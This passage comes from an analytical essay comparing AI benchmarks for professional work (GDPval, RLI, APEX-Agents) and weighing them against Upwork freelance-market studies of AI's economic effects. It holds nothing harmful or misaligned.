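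Low scores on RLI do not make high scores on GDPval wrong either. Mazeika and colleagues accept that models are near human parity on certain tasks common to many professions, such as writing, web search and administration. They see GDPval as a sign of AI's great potential to help people with their work, but not as a measure of whether AI could automate a whole project. On this reading, 47.6% is a fair measure of how often experts liked the AI's deliverables, and would be an overstatement only if someone read it as the share of jobs AI could take over.

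The distinction between tasks and projects is less sharp than it sounds. The golf club's booking procedure is a finished product that somebody could use the same day, but the earbuds animations are one part of a marketing campaign, and somebody else still has to choose the audience and write the product page. RLI's projects are usually larger than GDPval's tasks, but an AI that completed all of them would still not be running a business.

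The weakest step in the argument is inferring small economic effects from failed projects, because an AI that cannot replace a freelancer can still be useful to one. According to Brand and Burnham, the earbuds project took the freelancer 60 hours. Suppose an AI can't animate the earbuds properly but builds a rough 3D model that saves the freelancer 12 hours. RLI would count this as a failure, even though it would cut the freelancer's time by a fifth.

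Scale AI drew a similar conclusion from the first results, predicting that the immediate effect would be augmentation (helping people do their jobs) instead of mass automation. It also reported that agents were better at making something new than at editing or following a long, precise brief. In the engagement-ring project, one agent ignored the client's picture and supplied images of two new rings that did not match each other. A jeweller could perhaps use such images for ideas, but no client would accept them as the finished design. However, RLI does not test freelancers working with an AI, so it does not measure how much augmentation helps.

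Someone who argues from RLI can accept that AI is useful and still expect its effects to be modest. AI saves less time when it helps with a project than when it fully automates it, because a person has to check and repair the work. AI's inability to finish whole projects is therefore a good reason to expect modest effects up to 2025, but it is not a complete explanation, because the size of the effects also depends on how much AI helped with parts of projects.

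### Epoch AI's review

Brand and Burnham's February 2026 review of GDPval, RLI and APEX-Agents gives some support to each argument. They expect that as scores on all three benchmarks rise, AI will become more useful in practice, mainly as an assistant for separate tasks. But they think the tasks are too self-contained for even a very high score to show that AI could automate an entire profession.

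Brand and Burnham compare the three evaluations with SWE-bench Verified, which tests AI on a real but narrow part of a programmer's job. Coding agents have not removed the need for programmers, but they have changed how programmers spend their time. Brand and Burnham expect a similar change in other professions if models come close to full marks on the three evaluations. People would do less of the work by hand and spend more time planning it, delegating it and checking the results.

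On this view, a worker's output could rise a good deal without the job disappearing, so employment figures alone would not show the change. A consultant who used to spend three days building a financial model and one day discussing it with the client might spend half a day instructing the AI, a day checking its work and the rest of the time on clients.

Brand and Burnham also question whether longer tasks are worth more. An RLI project cost the original client about $600 on average, and two hours of an experienced corporate lawyer's time can cost more than that. An AI that could do only short legal tasks might therefore save as much money as one that could do long animation projects. So AI may not have to master RLI's long projects before it can have large economic effects.

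They base their expectation about usefulness on studying the tasks and tests, and do not compare scores with the time or money that models save at work. They also expected AI to take longer to master RLI than the other two, and so far it has. By November 2026 the best score on RLI was 41.3%, compared with 59.1% on APEX-Agents in Artificial Analysis' runs and 84.9% on GDPval in April.

### Fourteen months later

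RLI's scores stayed near zero for several months while GDPval's rose, but then they rose steeply too, reaching 41.3% about fourteen months after GDPval's 47.6%. If complete projects had needed something that better models could not supply, RLI's scores should have stayed near zero. The rise suggests that part of the original disagreement was a difference in difficulty, which progress in AI can close.

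The delay between the two evaluations has varied, however:

| Level | GDPval | RLI | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| About one in seven | GPT-4o, released in spring 2024 (12.4%) | Claude Fable 5, July 2026 (15.8%) | Over two years |
| Less than half | Claude Opus 4.1, September 2025 (47.6%) | Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 (41.3%) | Fourteen months |

GDPval's best score took well over a year to rise from the lower level to the higher one, while RLI's took four months. Adding fourteen months to the date of a GDPval score is therefore not a sound way to predict when RLI will match it.

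RLI scores have approached the level that GDPval scores had reached in 2025, but GDPval scores have also risen. In autumn 2025, the best RLI score was 45 points below the best GDPval score. In November 2026, the best RLI score was still almost 44 points below the latest GDPval score, although those two scores came from different models.

Some of the rise on RLI probably came from better test conditions, such as longer time limits and a critic. The fourteen-month comparison also depends on one model. The next best, Claude Opus 5.5, completed 21.3% of the projects. If that were the top score, RLI results would still look far behind the GDPval results from 2025.

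Even so, AI no longer fails nearly all complete projects. Fable 5.2 failed about 59% of them, and its successes included many that no agent could have managed a year earlier. Anyone who attributed AI's small effects to its failures on RLI should now expect those effects to grow.

That makes the two explanations easier to test. If the economic effects grow over the next few years as agents complete more projects, lack of ability probably held them back. If agents complete most of RLI and the effects remain small, slow adoption will look more likely, as will the possibility that RLI itself overstates what AI can do on the job because it leaves out teamwork and contact with clients. Economic data from before November 2026 cannot settle this, because they record what people did with weaker models.

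### Evidence from the freelance market

AI's effects should appear early in a freelance market, where slow organisations matter less. A client who hires by the job can give the next job to an AI without rebuilding a records system or dismissing anyone. Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, chose Upwork partly because changes in what clients want should show up there relatively quickly. They followed 49,610 freelancers who completed 2.26 million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026.

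Each type of freelance work has an exposure score, the share of its tasks that a language model alone could speed up at least twofold without lowering the quality. Legal translation scores 0.80, accounting 0.20 and photography 0.02. Siddiq and Zhang compared how demand for more and less exposed types of work changed after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. If contracts fell by 10% in translation and 3% in photography, for example, they would attribute the seven-point difference to AI. This assumes that demand for both would otherwise have changed in parallel.

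The table compares the most exposed work with work that has no exposure:

| Change since ChatGPT's release | Whole period | Last four quarters |
|---|---|---|
| Number of contracts | −7.0% | −9.6% |
| Importance of skills and reputation | −7.8% | −10.1% |
| Importance of price | +1.1% | +1.8% |
| Advantage of freelancers with strong profiles | −6.2% | −10.3% |

Most freelancers do much less exposed work than translators. At the sample's average score of 0.25, the same estimates imply that contracts fell by about 2.3% over the whole period and 3.1% in the last four quarters.

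Siddiq and Zhang predicted each freelancer's contracts from the person's self-description, credentials, reputation and hourly rate, and measured the importance of each factor by how much it contributed to the prediction. The contributions add up to the predicted demand, so total importance had to fall when the number of contracts fell. The hourly rate still became more important. In the last four quarters, demand also shifted towards cheaper freelancers in the most exposed work.

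Siddiq and Zhang interpret this as commoditisation, in which clients see freelancers as more interchangeable because AI evens out the quality of their work. If they are right, AI changed the market partly by helping less skilled people produce acceptable work, an effect that RLI's automation rate does not measure. But their data do not show which freelancers used AI.

OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* presents a November 2026 study with Upwork, in which Chin and colleagues linked ChatGPT use to changes in the mix of job posts. The study also looked at posts for AI-related projects. According to Makhana Mornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026), fixed-price budgets for these projects were about 52% higher than for similar work posted in the same month. AI-related hourly contracts took about 41% more hours in the first 90 days, but their posted rates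 were only 1.5% higher.

AI-related projects therefore seem to be larger without paying much more per hour. This is some evidence that AI creates freelance work as well as removing it, though the larger budgets could also mean that clients with more money are more interested in AI. It is weak evidence about whether an AI could do a freelancer's job, because a client who posts an AI-related project may want somebody to build a chatbot or connect one to a company's website.

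Both studies somewhat weaken the argument from GDPval. If AI could already do most exposed work and slow organisations were the only obstacle, a market of short contracts should probably have lost more than 7% to 10% of them, even in translation. But clients can also be slow to change their habits, and lower prices may have brought in new orders.

The argument from RLI has a different problem. Contracts fell in work exposed to AI while the best agents were completing less than 5% of RLI's projects, so AI evidently didn't have to complete such projects to affect demand. But the contracts that fell were for work that language models do well, and much of RLI consists of other kinds of work. Siddiq and Zhang's comparison counts audio and music production as unexposed, although sound work was among the first that agents completed on RLI. If AI audio tools reduced demand for that work too, the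 comparison would understate AI's total effect.

Both studies also have limitations. Siddiq and Zhang could not include freelancers who had closed their accounts by March 2026, so they may have missed some of the people AI affected most. They also left out anyone without a contract in 2022, so the number of contracts in the sample would fall if clients moved from established freelancers to newcomers, even if the whole market did not shrink. The OpenAI and Upwork study reports only associations.

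Neither study can show what happened to a job that a client never posted. The client may have done it with ChatGPT, given it to an employee or dropped the idea. The fall in contracts grew over time, but this does not settle the argument over adoption either, because clients could have been gradually learning to use AI or the models could have been getting better.
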